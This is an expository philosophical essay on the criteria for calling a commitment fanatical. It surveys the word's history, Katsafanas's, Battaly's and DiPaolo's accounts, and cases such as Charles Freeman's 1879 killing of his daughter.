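# Fanaticism: The Criteria for Identifying It in an Agent's Pursuit of a Goal

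## The word, the standard cases and what a criterion must do

Fanaticism is extreme, unyielding commitment to a goal. People who call a commitment fanatical usually think it has gone wrong. The goal can be a religious ideal, a political cause, a person, an activity or a state of affairs. Philosophers disagree about what separates a fanatic from someone who is merely very committed. They have proposed several marks: certainty that argument cannot change, one goal that overrides all others, willingness to sacrifice other values, and a claimed right to suppress opposition. Each is a candidate criterion, meaning a condition proposed as necessary for fanaticism, sufficient for it, or counting towards it by degree.

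John Locke, David Hume and Immanuel Kant all wrote about the fanatic, but *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) described present-day philosophical analyses as rare. Most people know the subject through one-liners. The abstract of the essay collection *Fanaticism and the History of Philosophy* (2023) repeats Winston Churchill's, that a fanatic is "someone who can't change his mind and won't change the subject". This gives two criteria, fixed certainty and a single all-consuming goal, but leaves out the harm most people fear a fanatic might do to them.

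### The history of the word

"Fanatic" comes from the Latin *fanum*, a temple. Perseus' entry for *fānātĭcus* gives the plain sense "pertaining to a temple", then applies the word to people inspired by a god, such as the priests of Bellona, a goddess of war, and of Cybele, the mother goddess. Its examples include priests prophesying in a frenzied chant and a slave tossing his head among the worshippers. Romans also used the adjective for a tree struck by lightning. Cicero already used it loosely for philosophers he thought superstitious and half mad.

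Katsafanas dates fanaticism's strong association with violence to the 1500s, when Martin Luther turned on the peasants and field preachers who claimed revelations of their own and were upsetting the social order. Luther's word was *Schwärmerei*, which evokes a maddened swarm. It stayed more common in German than *Fanatiker* until the mid-nineteenth century, and Kant treated the two as interchangeable. In English, Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of "fanatic" to 1550 as an adjective and 1644 as a noun. Locke, Shaftesbury and Hume more often wrote "enthusiast", meaning someone who claims private inspiration from God and therefore refuses to listen to reason.

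Fanaticism
shifted from a mainly religious to a political idea around the French Revolution, according to a Law and Religion Forum notice of Zachary Goldsmith's 2022 history of the concept. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Fanaticism*, an article from the 1860 edition, still defines the term as a religious exaltation that perverts reason, and allows a fanaticism for liberty or for patriotism only "by analogy". At the end of the century, as World Wide Words recounts, American baseball supporters became known as "fans". This gave the word a harmless use, which has complicated attempts to define it ever since.

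### Whether the word only expresses disapproval

This history suggests that "fanatic" may have no stable meaning beyond "committed to something I think unreasonable". Katsafanas collects fairly good evidence for this suspicion. Philipp Melanchthon, Luther's fellow reformer, denounced the "fanatic ravings" of the Anabaptists, and the other branches of Christianity freely made such charges in return. In 1836 John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that the abolitionists were waging "a war of religious and political fanaticism", while abolitionists said the same of slavery's defenders. Kant thought Taoists were fanatics, and Nietzsche thought the same of Kant. More recently, the American politician Newt Gingrich blamed "secular fanaticism" for attempts to ban crosses from public property.

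Katsafanas grants that people use the word this way but denies that this decides anything. "Egoist", "psychopath", "nihilist" and "skeptic" are also used loosely in ordinary talk, yet philosophers have made them precise enough to name interesting kinds of person. The reply is sound, but it shows only that a precise sense is possible. "Egoist" became usable because someone can say what an egoist is (roughly, a person who acts only for his own benefit) without first deciding whether to condemn him. "Fanatic" needs the same sort of description. William Wilberforce, the British campaigner against the slave trade, saw why this matters in 1816, when he attacked his opponents' bad criterion. He told the House of Commons that if feeling for the sufferings of others made a man a fanatic, then he was an incurable one.

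### The case of Charles Freeman

Most discussions start from stock figures such as the jihadist and the violent white nationalist. Katsafanas adds the case of a real man, published in the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal* in 1880, when doctors still recognised fanaticism as a mental disorder.

Charles Freeman was a farmer and mail carrier in a Massachusetts village, with a wife and two daughters. He belonged to the Adventists, a Christian movement that expects Christ's return. In February 1878, aged 33, he heard a sermon, decided that nobody lived up to the religion they professed, and resolved to do so himself. He began to receive what he took for communications from God, which came whether or not he wanted them. One told him to give up sexual relations with his wife. On 29 April 1879 she read him a paper on Abraham's sacrifice of Isaac and asked whether he could make such a sacrifice.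 Within a day he concluded that God required him to kill her or one of the children. A tramp thanked him for a generous meal by giving him an old knife.

Freeman woke at about one in the morning with a vision of who the victim was to be. His wife tried to talk him out of it. He assured her that this was only a test of faith and that God would stop him, as God had stopped Abraham. He held the knife up for a long time so that God could intervene, brought it down on the bed, raised it again and killed his daughter. He then had a revelation that she would rise by morning. When she did not, he had another that she would rise on the third day, and he persuaded some twenty fellow Adventists of this with the body in front of them. The constable arrested the couple the next day. Freeman told the family doctor that he would kill the other child too if the Lord required it, while his wife sat darning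 stockings. The third day passed, but Freeman was not troubled. He said that Scripture uses the word "day" in its own sense and that he did not know how long such a day was.

Katsafanas draws six features from this case and the stock ones:

1. The fanatic's commitment does not waver. No cost makes him give up the goal, his own death included, and neither do poor odds of achieving it.
2. His certainty does not waver either. It does not follow the evidence, and he puts other people's disagreement down to their error.
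3. The defect of reason is local. On everything except the fixed point he can think perfectly well.
4. He is intolerant, often violently so, and imposes his goal on people who do not share it.
5. The goal often has a religious source, though Katsafanas does not think it must.
6. He belongs to a group, understands himself through it, and typically has another group to oppose.

The third is surprising. Freeman argued coherently, and his point about "day" was respectable, since readers of the Bible have long found the term ambiguous. Katsafanas finds the same in the pamphlets of the jihadist group ISIS, whose writers cared about consistency and argued step by step from their premises to atrocious conclusions. So a criterion would have to identify the one point at which fanatics stop reasoning, because a measure of how well someone reasons in general will miss them.

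Freeman may have been insane, which makes him a more disputable example of fanaticism than Katsafanas and the doctor who wrote up the case took him to be. On 10 May 1879 the Spectator called the killing "criminal fanaticism" and, in the same paragraph, repeated the report that Freeman was mad. According to Damn Interesting's *Apparent Homicide* (2017), a popular history of the affair, a finding of insanity at first kept him from trial, and he announced that he represented Christ "in all his parts, prophet, priest and king". After four years in an asylum he acknowledged the horror of what he had done. A jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, and he went back to the asylum, which later released him as harmless. If Freeman was deluded, his case alone cannot show how a fanatic differs from a man with a psychotic illness. His wife may be more instructive. In the surviving accounts, she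 had no visions and argued against the killing, but came to accept it because her husband assured her that it was God's will.

The six features also do not always occur together, so a list of them is only a starting point for a definition. A person can be far more confident in equality or environmental protection than the arguments warrant and still be entirely peaceful, while someone else can force on others an ideal that he half doubts. Freeman does not display all six features equally well. Katsafanas remarks that Freeman's particular commitments seem to have shifted with whatever he had read or experienced in the past few days.

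### Three features that recent accounts share

In a later paper, *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, Katsafanas (2024) cuts the list down to what his account shares with those of Quassim Cassam and Heather Battaly, the other main parties to the recent debate. The fanatic is wholeheartedly committed to his goal, rigidly certain about it, and willing to sacrifice his own and other people's interests for it.

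The agreement is looser than it sounds. Battaly defines the fanatic by obsessive caring, focus and pursuit, and doesn't include certainty among her conditions. The losses she has in mind are the other things the fanatic wanted to do but neglects, and nobody else need lose anything.

Even in their strongest form, the three features also fit people who are not fanatics. Nelson Mandela gave himself to his cause without reserve, did not doubt it, and accepted enormous hardship to keep it going. Many civil rights and environmental campaigners fit the same description, and so do parents. A father who moves his whole family across the country for the sake of one sick child has no doubt that the child is worth it, and the move brings hardship to his wife and other children as well as to him. Few people would call him a fanatic. Katsafanas concludes that an account limited to these features groups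 the admirable with the vicious, when the point of having the concept is to tell them apart.

Battaly can answer that Mandela may well count as a fanatic, because on her view fanaticism is neutral and can have a good, bad or indifferent goal. Katsafanas appeals instead to ordinary usage, which treats fanaticism as bad and which he says deserves "at least a minor presumption" in its favour. The presumption is only minor because ordinary usage also includes baseball fanatics and Beyoncé fanatics, uses he sets aside as derivative or metaphorical. His better argument is that a definition should pick out something no other word covers, and "obsession" already covers the devoted birdwatcher.

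### The choices a definition must make

Part of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a definition, such as strict conditions or a scale. A single fanatic who lacks a condition shows that it is not necessary, and a single non-fanatic who meets a whole set of conditions shows that the set is not sufficient, as Mandela does for the three shared features. In 2019 Katsafanas wrote that there is no such thing as an isolated fanatic, so one convincing example would refute the claim. In the 2024 version, a person is fanatical "to the extent that" she meets four conditions, including group identity, so an isolated person would presumably score lower. This is more forgiving but harder to test. The wording does not settle whether the extent depends on how many conditions someone meets or how strongly she meets each, and without a threshold nobody is definitely excluded. A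 scale can still be challenged in one way, by showing that people who score very high on a feature are not fanatics at all, which would mean that the feature does not measure fanaticism.

A criterion can also look at either the agent's attitude or the content of the goal. Rovers (2021), in *Defining Fanaticism, essentially*, a Leiden student thesis, calls definitions by attitude formal and definitions by particular ideas, values or beliefs substantive. Cassam's definition is partly substantive because it says that fanatics pursue "perverted ideals", a phrase he includes to exclude certain abolitionists. Katsafanas objects by imagining two people who are psychologically as alike as can be, one with a good goal and one with a bad goal. Calling only the second a fanatic adds nothing to the observation that his goal is bad. Two people can also share a goal when only one of them is fanatical about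 it. And English uses the same words for stubbornness, arrogance or cruelty in good and bad causes, because these words describe the person.

That last argument depends on which words one picks. "Racist" also describes a person, but it applies only to people who hold views of a certain content. The imaginary pair is more persuasive because it isolates what the substantive clause contributes. It shows that a bad goal is the wrong thing to add to the attitude, though not that the attitude alone is enough.

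A definition must also specify who or what can be fanatical. Katsafanas treats fanaticism as a vice, a lasting feature of someone's psychology, so one riot after a football match would not make a man a fanatic. The Spectator used "criminal fanaticism" to describe a deed. Tietjen and Townsend's collection on the philosophy of fanaticism has chapters on collective belief and group fanaticism, and Freeman's congregation shows why groups need separate treatment. Its members heard his story, saw the body, and (in Damn Interesting's telling) went home and carried on with their lives. Perhaps hardly any of them was a fanatic individually, but together they upheld his certainty when an outsider would have sent for the constable.

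### Tests for a criterion

A good criterion has to include the clear cases and exclude the clear non-cases, but it is hard to agree on which are clear. A report of June 1879 in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, relays the opinion that Freeman had the same fanaticism that led the Aztecs to human sacrifice. But Freeman was breaking with nearly everything his society expected, while an Aztec priest was doing what was expected of him. A criterion designed to cover both may track only horror at the result. It is safer to begin with cases that people of different politics and religions would sort in the same way, and then use the criterion to decide the rest.

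A criterion must also do more than restate disapproval, which many well-known definitions fail to do. Rovers points to Voltaire, who traced fanaticism to "the excesses of the passions", and to William James, who called it loyalty carried to a "convulsive extreme". Calling a passion excessive already judges it, so the definition is circular. What counts as extreme depends on the speaker's own position, and to a fanatic the moderate is extreme. Rovers attributes the problem to fanaticism being a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates and cannot be reduced to either function.

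Banning all evaluative words would be too strict, because every current account uses some. Cassam writes of "unwarranted contempt", Battaly of what "objectively counts as obsessive", and Katsafanas of an exaggerated sense of threat. An evaluative word is acceptable if someone can apply it without first taking a side on the goal. A man's friends and enemies can both investigate, at least in principle, whether he exaggerates a threat, but whether his ideal is perverted is exactly what they disagree about. By this standard, Calhoun and Wilberforce should be able to agree on whether a particular abolitionist was a fanatic while still disagreeing about slavery.

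## Certainty that argument cannot change

Early modern philosophers mostly treated fanaticism as a fault in how a person reasons. On their view, nobody can argue a fanatic out of the one thing that matters most to him. Katsafanas finds this view in Locke, Shaftesbury, Hume and Kant, calls it the Enlightenment account, and reduces it to three conditions:

1. The person is unwaveringly committed to a goal.
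2. He will not subject the goal, or the premises behind it, to rational criticism.
3. He presumes that the goal has a non-rational sanction, meaning support from outside the kind of reasoning that people can share and check.

Thomas Müntzer, a German preacher whom Luther regarded as a fanatic, seems to meet all three. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Katsafanas writes that Müntzer claimed that the Holy Spirit had inspired his beliefs and that they therefore overrode scripture and the established authorities. Quoting the Bible at him would have been useless. He took a leading part in the Peasants' War of 1524–25, in which about 100,000 peasants died, and his captors tortured and executed him.

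### What each philosopher added

In the chapter on enthusiasm in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke described people who see a light in their own minds and think it "needs no other proof but its own evidence". They feel God's hand moving them and think they cannot be wrong about what they feel. Locke judged such certainty by a more general standard, that nobody should believe a proposition more firmly than its proofs support. By this standard, excessive certainty is a matter of degree. A father who is slightly too sure of his son's talent for the violin has much less of it than Müntzer had.

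Hume observed in "Of Superstition and Enthusiasm" that a belief in divine approval rules out very little. Once a man considers himself God's favourite, "every whimsy is consecrated", so the same feeling can lead him to pray more or to kill someone. He also stops trusting morality as a guide, and so loses another possible restraint. Hume attributed this condition to hope, pride, presumption and a warm imagination, combined with ignorance.

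Shaftesbury worried more about crowds. "Fury flies from face to face", he wrote, and he compared enthusiasm to a disease that people catch on sight. Katsafanas counts him as a source for all three conditions, but the passage he quotes as evidence is about how passion spreads, not about refusing criticism or claiming a special sanction. Passion could spread this way even among people who would not defend it the next day.

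Kant distinguished enthusiasm (*Enthusiasmus*) from fanaticism (*Schwärmerei*). The enthusiast is "inflamed beyond the appropriate degree" by some principle, such as patriotism, friendship or religion, while the fanatic believes that he is in immediate communion with a higher nature. Katsafanas illustrates the difference with a football supporter who riots after a match. Once he has calmed down, he will admit that he got carried away. A fanatic who has calmed down still insists that he was right, because he thinks he has an authority for what he did. The English writers used "enthusiast" for someone who claims private inspiration, whom Kant would call a fanatic. Kant did not always keep to his distinction. In a letter of 1793 he called Maria von Herbert, who had written to him in despair, a little *Schwärmerin* and mentally deranged, which Katsafanas considers plainly wrong.

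### Why it matters where the certainty comes from

Refusing to entertain doubts isn't a fault in itself. Katsafanas gives the example of a person who refuses to doubt that triangles have three sides, and who may be perfectly rational. More controversially, so may someone who refuses to doubt that her own mental faculties are generally reliable. Müntzer differs from the first person in the basis for his certainty. He relied on a feeling that he took to be the Holy Spirit, whereas a triangle has three sides by definition.

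Applying the criterion requires a theory of which grounds for belief are legitimate. The Enlightenment philosophers each had one. In Kant's, roughly, the fanatic claims to have experienced something that cannot be experienced, so his ground cannot be what he thinks it is. Katsafanas uses the distinction between rational and non-rational grounds without defending any of these theories, and concedes that if nobody can draw the distinction, an account of fanaticism that relies on it will fail.

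The Enlightenment account seems to make Saul of Tarsus a fanatic, because on the road to Damascus he saw a light, heard the voice of Jesus and took it as authoritative. Katsafanas thinks Hume would have welcomed this result. Kant cited Muhammad and John of Leyden, an Anabaptist who led a rebellion in Münster, both of whom his readers were less likely to defend than Saul. But a Christian and an atheist could agree on every fact about Saul's psychology and still disagree about whether revelation was a legitimate ground for his certainty. This is a serious weakness, because people should be able to apply the criterion without first taking sides, and when the goal is religious, the legitimacy of revelation is often what they are arguing about.

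One way to repair the criterion would be to ask only whether other people can check the ground for someone's certainty. This is more neutral but too broad. Nobody else can check whether a man has a headache, but he isn't at fault for refusing to doubt that he has one.

It is also unclear that every fanatic needs a special sanction. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, distributed a 1,518-page manifesto that blamed Islam, feminism and political correctness for various social problems. These are claims about public matters, which a person can believe without a revelation. A defender of the Enlightenment account would have to find some premise that Breivik held on non-rational grounds. There may well be one, but if the defender infers it only from Breivik's refusal to change his mind, the non-rational sanction adds nothing to the refusal of criticism.

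### The pope and the sage

Katsafanas attacks the account from the other direction, by arguing that someone can meet all three conditions without being a fanatic. His first example is Pope Francis, and the argument has five premises:

1. Francis's commitment to Catholic doctrine was lifelong and did not waver.
2. He would debate how to apply the core truths of the faith but not the truths themselves, which he called a "nonnegotiable inheritance" in a book written with the rabbi Abraham Skorka.
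3. He held these truths on the ground that God had revealed them.
4. He was peaceful, condemned violence and preached religious toleration.
5. The Enlightenment philosophers themselves associated fanaticism with violent intolerance, so by their own standards they should not want to include him.

A reviewer of Katsafanas's paper questioned whether Francis really refused criticism. Francis may have meant only that someone who gives up these truths is no longer a Catholic, which would leave a Catholic free to examine them and even doubt them in private. Katsafanas accepts this as a fair reading but replies that we can imagine a slightly different Francis who does refuse criticism. This reply works because a counterexample to a sufficient condition only has to be possible.

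The premise about revelation is more doubtful than Katsafanas allows. Locke, Hume and Kant were writing about people who think God communicates with them directly. Francis took his doctrine from the Apostles through the Church, while Müntzer thought his private inspiration could overrule anything others had handed down. A defender could say that inherited doctrine is the wrong kind of sanction, so Francis falls outside the account. But a peaceful mystic who claims to see the truth for himself would still be a counterexample.

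Katsafanas's second example, taken from Kant, is close to such a mystic. In *The End of All Things* Kant mocked Laozi, the founder of Taoism, and Chinese philosophers who sat in dark rooms with their eyes closed, trying to sense their own nothingness. Katsafanas applies this to an idealised Buddhist sage wholly committed to the annihilation of the self. Several Buddhist schools hold that reaching this goal takes Right Insight, a way of seeing reality that goes beyond ordinary reasoning, so the sage's ground for certainty is both direct and non-rational. Katsafanas does less to show that the sage refuses criticism. Buddhist philosophers such as Nāgārjuna argued at length, and Katsafanas acknowledges in a note that the claims about insight can be stated in rational terms. But a sage who won't discuss the matter is easy enough to imagine.

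The three conditions come in degrees, so Katsafanas also compares how high people would score on them. Francis and the sage would score extremely high. Charles Freeman would score lower on the first condition because his particular commitments kept shifting, but he is the fanatic. Katsafanas infers that high scores are not correlated with fanaticism. A few hand-picked cases cannot establish that about people in general, but they do show that a very high score isn't enough to make someone a fanatic. Katsafanas adds that many ordinary religious believers, at least to some extent, refuse criticism of their faith and rest it on a non-rational sanction, and it would be odd to call them all fanatics.

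Katsafanas concludes that the Enlightenment philosophers defined a real condition but gave it the wrong name. He calls a person who meets their three conditions a true believer. Eric Hoffer used the phrase as the title of his well-known book on mass movements, but a true believer in Katsafanas's sense need not belong to any movement.

### Whether a defender could accept the verdicts

Kant himself judged the sage to be a fanatic. The French philosopher Pierre Bayle called Catholics fanatics because they gave the pope unquestionable authority. Hume included the Quakers, now known mainly for refusing to fight, in his list of fanatics, and in the same essay he remarked that enthusiastic sects are furious when they begin and soon become gentle. So a defender of this criterion would have precedent for saying that fanaticism is a state of mind which sometimes leads to violence, and that Francis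 and the sage are peaceful fanatics.

Voltaire called the man who has visions an enthusiast, and reserved "fanatic" for the man who "supports his madness with murder". This definition excludes Francis and the sage. Katsafanas considers a similar view, on which a fanatic is a true believer who is also violent, and objects that it would not be very interesting philosophically. He wants to know whether something about how a person holds his values turns a true believer into a fanatic, as opposed to an accident such as a bad temper or a bump on the head. His objection doesn't show that Voltaire's definition is false. A worse problem is that a man who has resolved to kill for his visions would not be a fanatic until he killed someone, although nothing in his mind need change in between.

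Accepting the verdicts is consistent, but the three conditions then don't help anyone tell dangerous fanatics from harmless ones. If Müntzer and a harmless hermit are fanatics to the same degree, someone who learns that his neighbour is a fanatic still has to find out whether to be afraid of him.

### Devotion

In *Philosophy of Devotion*, Katsafanas (2022) takes a more radical position than in his earlier work, denying that certainty beyond the reach of argument is necessarily a defect. He calls a commitment dialectically invulnerable if no argument, distinction, clarification or other move in a discussion would dislodge it, even one that showed it to be unjustified or inconsistent with the person's other commitments. The person may still consider objections and alternatives and think about how to justify the commitment, but whether she keeps it does not depend on the outcome. This is much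 harder to notice than a refusal to hear criticism, since she may discuss objections willingly and well.

Katsafanas defines devotion by three conditions. The agent is committed to engaging with some object in the appropriate ways, the commitment is dialectically invulnerable, and she is disposed to keep it that way. The object need not come first in her life. Katsafanas says that he could be devoted to philosophy and still readily drop it to save a life or help a friend.

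The book discusses the real case of Julia "Butterfly" Hill, who climbed a thousand-year-old redwood in California in December 1997 to stop a lumber company from felling it, and lived on two small platforms 180 feet up for 738 days. Katsafanas raises the objection that she gave two years of her life to save about an acre of trees while the world was losing some 70,000 acres of forest a day. Suppose a woman in her position hears this from a friend at the foot of the tree, checks the figures, finds them correct and admits that she has no good answer. She would now have to come down if she had climbed up only because it seemed the most efficient way to protect forests. But if she is devoted, she can concede everything and stay where she is, because she never made staying depend on winning the argument. She may even ask the friend for more objections, having already decided that none will make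 her come down. Hill came down when the company agreed to spare her tree and the others within 200 feet.

The example also shows how hard it is to establish that someone is dialectically invulnerable. The definition covers every possible argument, and the friend has tried only one. One successful argument would prove that the woman was not devoted, but even if many failed, it might only be because nobody has thought of the right one yet.

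Katsafanas's case for the rationality of devotion starts from the sceptical claim that reasonable people can always find good grounds for questioning their basic commitments. In particular, they cannot justify the relative weights they give to competing considerations, such as a forest and the livelihoods of loggers. People who accept this but leave every commitment open to argument will find that reasons which used to settle things for them no longer do. The John Templeton Foundation's *Devotion Without Fanaticism* describes the same danger, saying that courage can overcome fear but not ambiguity, and that serious reflection wears certainty away. Devotion protects a person's commitments from this loss of certainty. Someone who thought, with Kant, that reason could establish the most important values would not need this protection, but Katsafanas sees no hope that reason can do so.

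Even if we accept the scepticism, the argument justifies only having some commitments of this kind, and Katsafanas accepts that it gives no good reason to pick any particular ones. His book compares Hill with three London schoolgirls who travelled to Syria in 2015 to join ISIS. One of them, Shamima Begum, said in a 2019 interview that she did not regret going. All three of her children died, and she spent several years trying to return to London. Katsafanas finds the girls' goal abhorrent, but he thinks that they, like Hill, were looking for something to devote themselves to. If he is right, unshakeable certainty cannot be what makes a person a fanatic. He thinks the difference lies mainly in how the person experiences disagreement.

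### Evidence that other people disagree

Joshua DiPaolo still tries to locate the fault in the fanatic's reasoning, but describes it more narrowly. In *The Fragile Epistemology of Fanaticism* (2019), he begins with two arguments that fanatics' beliefs may be rational. The first is that fanatics have a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they have very little information and what they have supports their worldview. The second is that they live in echo chambers, social networks that give them reason to trust insiders and distrust everyone else. A boy may be reasonable to believe that the neighbouring people are plotting to destroy his own if that is what he learns from all his teachers, relatives and books.

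DiPaolo replies that both arguments leave out higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good one's evidence is or how well one has judged it. Fanatics usually know that many people disagree with them, and often that these people reject the sources fanatics rely on. The boy may never have met a neighbour, but if he knows that most of the world considers his schoolbooks propaganda, he has a reason to look at them again. According to DiPaolo, the fanatic instead takes the disagreement as a threat to his identity. Anyone who calls fanatical beliefs rational must therefore excuse this treatment of higher-order evidence.

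How damaging this is depends on what disagreement requires of people. *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview* (Ranalli 2020) sets out three positions on disagreements about fundamental principles. Conciliatory philosophers think people should always give the other side's principles some weight and become less confident in their own. Steadfast philosophers think it is sometimes rational to hold firm. Many followers of Wittgenstein think fundamental principles lie outside such rational assessment altogether. If the conciliatory view is correct, the fanatic is at fault just for not reconsidering, but so is an abolitionist in a slaveholding town who knows that everyone around him disagrees and remains as sure as before. If the steadfast view is correct, either of them might be entitled to stand firm, and DiPaolo's diagnosis depends entirely on the fanatic's sense of threat. DiPaolo takes that part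 from Katsafanas's account of fanaticism, on which people think their values lose standing when others question them, so the agreement between the two philosophers is not independent confirmation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that certainty contributes to fanaticism when combined with perceived opposition. *Discordant knowing* (2024) reports nine psychological studies of people who feel that they know something while believing that most others are against it. When experimenters induced this state about the 2020 US presidential election in one study and the morality of abortion in another, participants became more fanatical about those topics. Antivaccine fanatics and followers of a fanatical religious group also showed more discordant knowing than non-fanatics did. The experiments are stronger evidence than these group comparisons, which can't show whether the discordant knowing or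 the fanaticism came first. But a state induced in an experiment differs from the lasting vice that Katsafanas describes, so the results are more relevant to how fanaticism might start than to what it is.

### People who change their minds

Some apparent fanatics have completely changed their minds, which Churchill's fanatic can't do. In May 2017 American police arrested Devon Arthurs, who confessed to murdering his two roommates. All three had been active neo-Nazis. Arthurs had recently decided to convert to Islam, and killed his roommates in retaliation for the violence that neo-Nazis encourage against Muslims. Katsafanas thinks that having some authoritarian creed mattered more to Arthurs than which creed it was.

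Aljoša Kravanja's chapter in Tietjen and Townsend's collection discusses whether changing our minds can make us fanatics, and links this question to overconfidence. The link might be that a convert can tell his critics he used to think as they do, and treat his past change of mind as proof that he is still willing to change it.

A defender of the certainty criterion has a good reply to Arthurs. *On the Value of Changing Your Mind* gives the example of Albert Einstein, whom people admire for repeatedly changing his views, including on gravitational waves, in response to evidence. Changing opinions arbitrarily is not praiseworthy. If a crisis or a vision moves someone from one creed to another, both commitments may have been beyond the reach of argument while he held them. So we need to know what changed a convert's mind. The case is harder if someone left his old creed because of a good argument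 and now holds the new one with total certainty. The criterion still applies to him, but only to his present commitment, and his past will not show that he is now closed to argument.

Heather Battaly doubts that fanatics have to be closed-minded. Katsafanas defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and both he and Cassam think that fanatics display it. Cassam denies that the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison was a fanatic, partly because Garrison could still think critically. Battaly's own definition is based on obsession, so it could include a campaigner who reads every criticism of her cause and revises her opinions when the critics are right, but still neglects everything else in her life for it. Arguments about closed-mindedness won't settle whether she is a fanatic or only obsessed, because that depends on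 the existing dispute over Battaly's definition.

Battaly also argues that even if fanatics are closed-minded, their closed-mindedness need not be an intellectual vice. This claim is more damaging than her other one because it does not depend on her definition. An abolitionist who refused to seriously consider whether some people are natural slaves was dismissing a possibility that his society treated as open, but it is hard to see what he would have learned by considering it.

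Asking what would change someone's mind is still a good way to find where their reasoning stops. With Freeman it would have led to the revelations, even though most of his conversation sounded sensible. It would also find such a point in the sage and in the woman up the redwood, but the answers would not show what any of the three was prepared to do to people who disagreed. The question would also miss some dangerous people, such as an official who tortures heretics but would stop if one of them gave him a good enough argument.

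## One goal that overrides the agent's others

The other half of Churchill's remark is that a fanatic "won't change the subject", a fault that has little to do with certainty. Heather Battaly's 2023 account of fanaticism centers on a similar fault, neglecting everything else for the sake of one goal.

### Battaly's three conditions

As Katsafanas quotes the account, a fanatic about some object must be disposed to:

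1. care about it so strongly that her motivation to pursue it outweighs her other strong motivations and "objectively counts as a passionate obsession";
2. focus on opportunities to pursue it at the expense of opportunities for other things she is strongly motivated to pursue, to a degree that objectively counts as obsessive;
3. act in pursuit of it even at the expense of acting on those other motivations, where her behaviour also objectively counts as obsessive.

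A fanatic must meet all three criteria. A man who longs above all to write a novel, and neglects his other ambitions while he daydreams about it, meets only the first two if he never writes a word.

Each condition compares the goal with other things the same person strongly wants. Battaly gives the example of a Yankees fan who can't go to a school play because there is a game on. If he badly wanted to see his daughter perform, he has neglected something he cares about for the game. If he has no interest in his daughter, he gives up nothing he wants by missing the play, so it doesn't count towards his fanaticism. This oddly makes the worse father less of a fanatic. Battaly also expects competing motivations to wane and disappear in people far above the threshold, who would then have nothing left to neglect. She could answer that they are still disposed to neglect any other strong wish they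 might come to have, but that is much harder to check than whether someone missed a play.

Battaly deliberately includes baseball because she thinks Cassam and Katsafanas focused too much on violent religious and political cases and so missed "fanaticism in its more mundane forms". Her other examples include gaming, fitness, bird-watching, bacteriology, Justin Bieber and iPhones. She hopes to find conditions that all fanatics meet, including violent ones, by starting from the whole range.

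Wojtowicz, Archer and Fruh (2026), in *Fans and fanaticism*, support her on this. They argue that devoted sports fandom is often a form of fanaticism, and because people often regard fandom as valuable, they suggest a value-neutral account of fanaticism. When the goal is harmless, they trace some of the evils of fanaticism to the fan's vulnerability to exploitation. Businesses can exploit his devotion for money, and others can exploit it through sportswashing, the use of sport to improve a bad reputation. This usefully explains how fanaticism can be bad for a fanatic who threatens no one. Their argument won't persuade Katsafanas, though, because he can accept every similarity between a football supporter and a jihadist and still say that the supporter lacks the feature that matters.

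### Three ways for a goal to win

Battaly's conditions don't specify how the fanatic's goal overrides her other goals. It might have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of anything else makes up for any loss to it. It might have a very large but finite weight, so that enough of something else could outweigh it. Or it might occupy her attention so completely that she never weighs her other goals.

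Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl are collecting signatures against a new road, and each has a young daughter. On Saturday each of them could collect 10 signatures, but they would miss their daughters' school play. We can measure everything they care about apart from the petition in points, and each of them would lose 50 points by missing the play.

- Anna gives the petition lexical priority. Ten signatures are better than none, so she goes canvassing.
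- Ben counts each signature as worth 100 points. He compares 10 × 100 = 1,000 with 50 and goes canvassing.
- Carl would count a signature as worth only 2 points if he thought about it. Since 10 × 2 = 20 is less than 50, he would then go to the play. But he is so absorbed in the petition that the play never enters his mind, and he goes canvassing.

A week later each daughter wakes up with severe stomach pain, and leaving her to canvass would cost 5,000 points. Anna still goes. Ben compares 1,000 with 5,000 and takes his daughter to the doctor. Carl hardly registers that his daughter is ill and goes out. Now suppose that a grandmother phones beforehand and makes each parent think about the child:

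| | School play | School play, after a call | Sick child | Sick child, after a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (lexical priority) | canvasses | canvasses | canvasses | canvasses |
| Ben (large finite weight) | canvasses | canvasses | sees doctor | sees doctor |
| Carl (crowding out) | canvasses | attends play | canvasses | sees doctor |

If an overriding goal is one the agent puts first whenever it conflicts with their other goals, then of the three, only Anna treats the petition as overriding. But Ben isn't necessarily milder. If he could collect 60 signatures, they would be worth 6,000 points to him, and he too would leave the sick child. If he valued each signature at a million points, he would act as Anna does in any situation he was likely to face, so it would be strange to call only her a fanatic.

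Lexical priority is also probably more extreme than what most people mean when they say that their cause "comes before everything". Almost anything Anna does could slightly affect the petition, so her other goals would matter only when two options were equally good for it. If she treats chances in the same way, a one-in-a-million chance of one more signature would make her leave her daughter. Real people who say such things may be more like Ben, with a very high weight on their cause.

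Battaly's word "outweighs" fits Ben, and her condition about focus fits Carl. Carl's case also shows that the first condition is ambiguous. The petition is the only thing that moves him on Saturday, although he doesn't think it more important than his daughter. Battaly's condition is about motivation, so he can probably meet it. She allows that a fanatic might act against his own better judgement, but doesn't think he must.

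### Motivational imbalance

Psychologists have a theory about people like Carl. Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the psychology of extremism* that extremism comes from motivational imbalance, in which one need overrides a person's other basic concerns. A moderate person's needs restrain one another. When she is hungry, she still won't eat something foul, because she also cares about her health and about taste. When one need overrides the others, they no longer restrain it.

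Kruglanski (2018), in *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, illustrates the imbalance in which one need overrides others with a very hungry person who will eat anything and a workaholic who sacrifices relationships, health and even autonomy. He treats imbalance as a matter of degree, since any active need briefly and slightly dominates the others. Even flies show something like it. As they get hungrier, they tolerate more bitter and possibly toxic contaminants in their food, and their taste neurons become more sensitive to sweetness and less sensitive to bitterness. In animals, the state usually ends when they satisfy the need. Kruglanski thinks people can stay in it for much longer if they have a story that justifies their behaviour and a trusted group that endorses it.

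The theory adds to Battaly's conditions by explaining why a narrow focus can change what a person is willing to do, as well as how she spends her time. If a man's fear of prison and his affection for his neighbours both fade, he might consider burning down a neighbour's house, even if he didn't have a violent temperament before.

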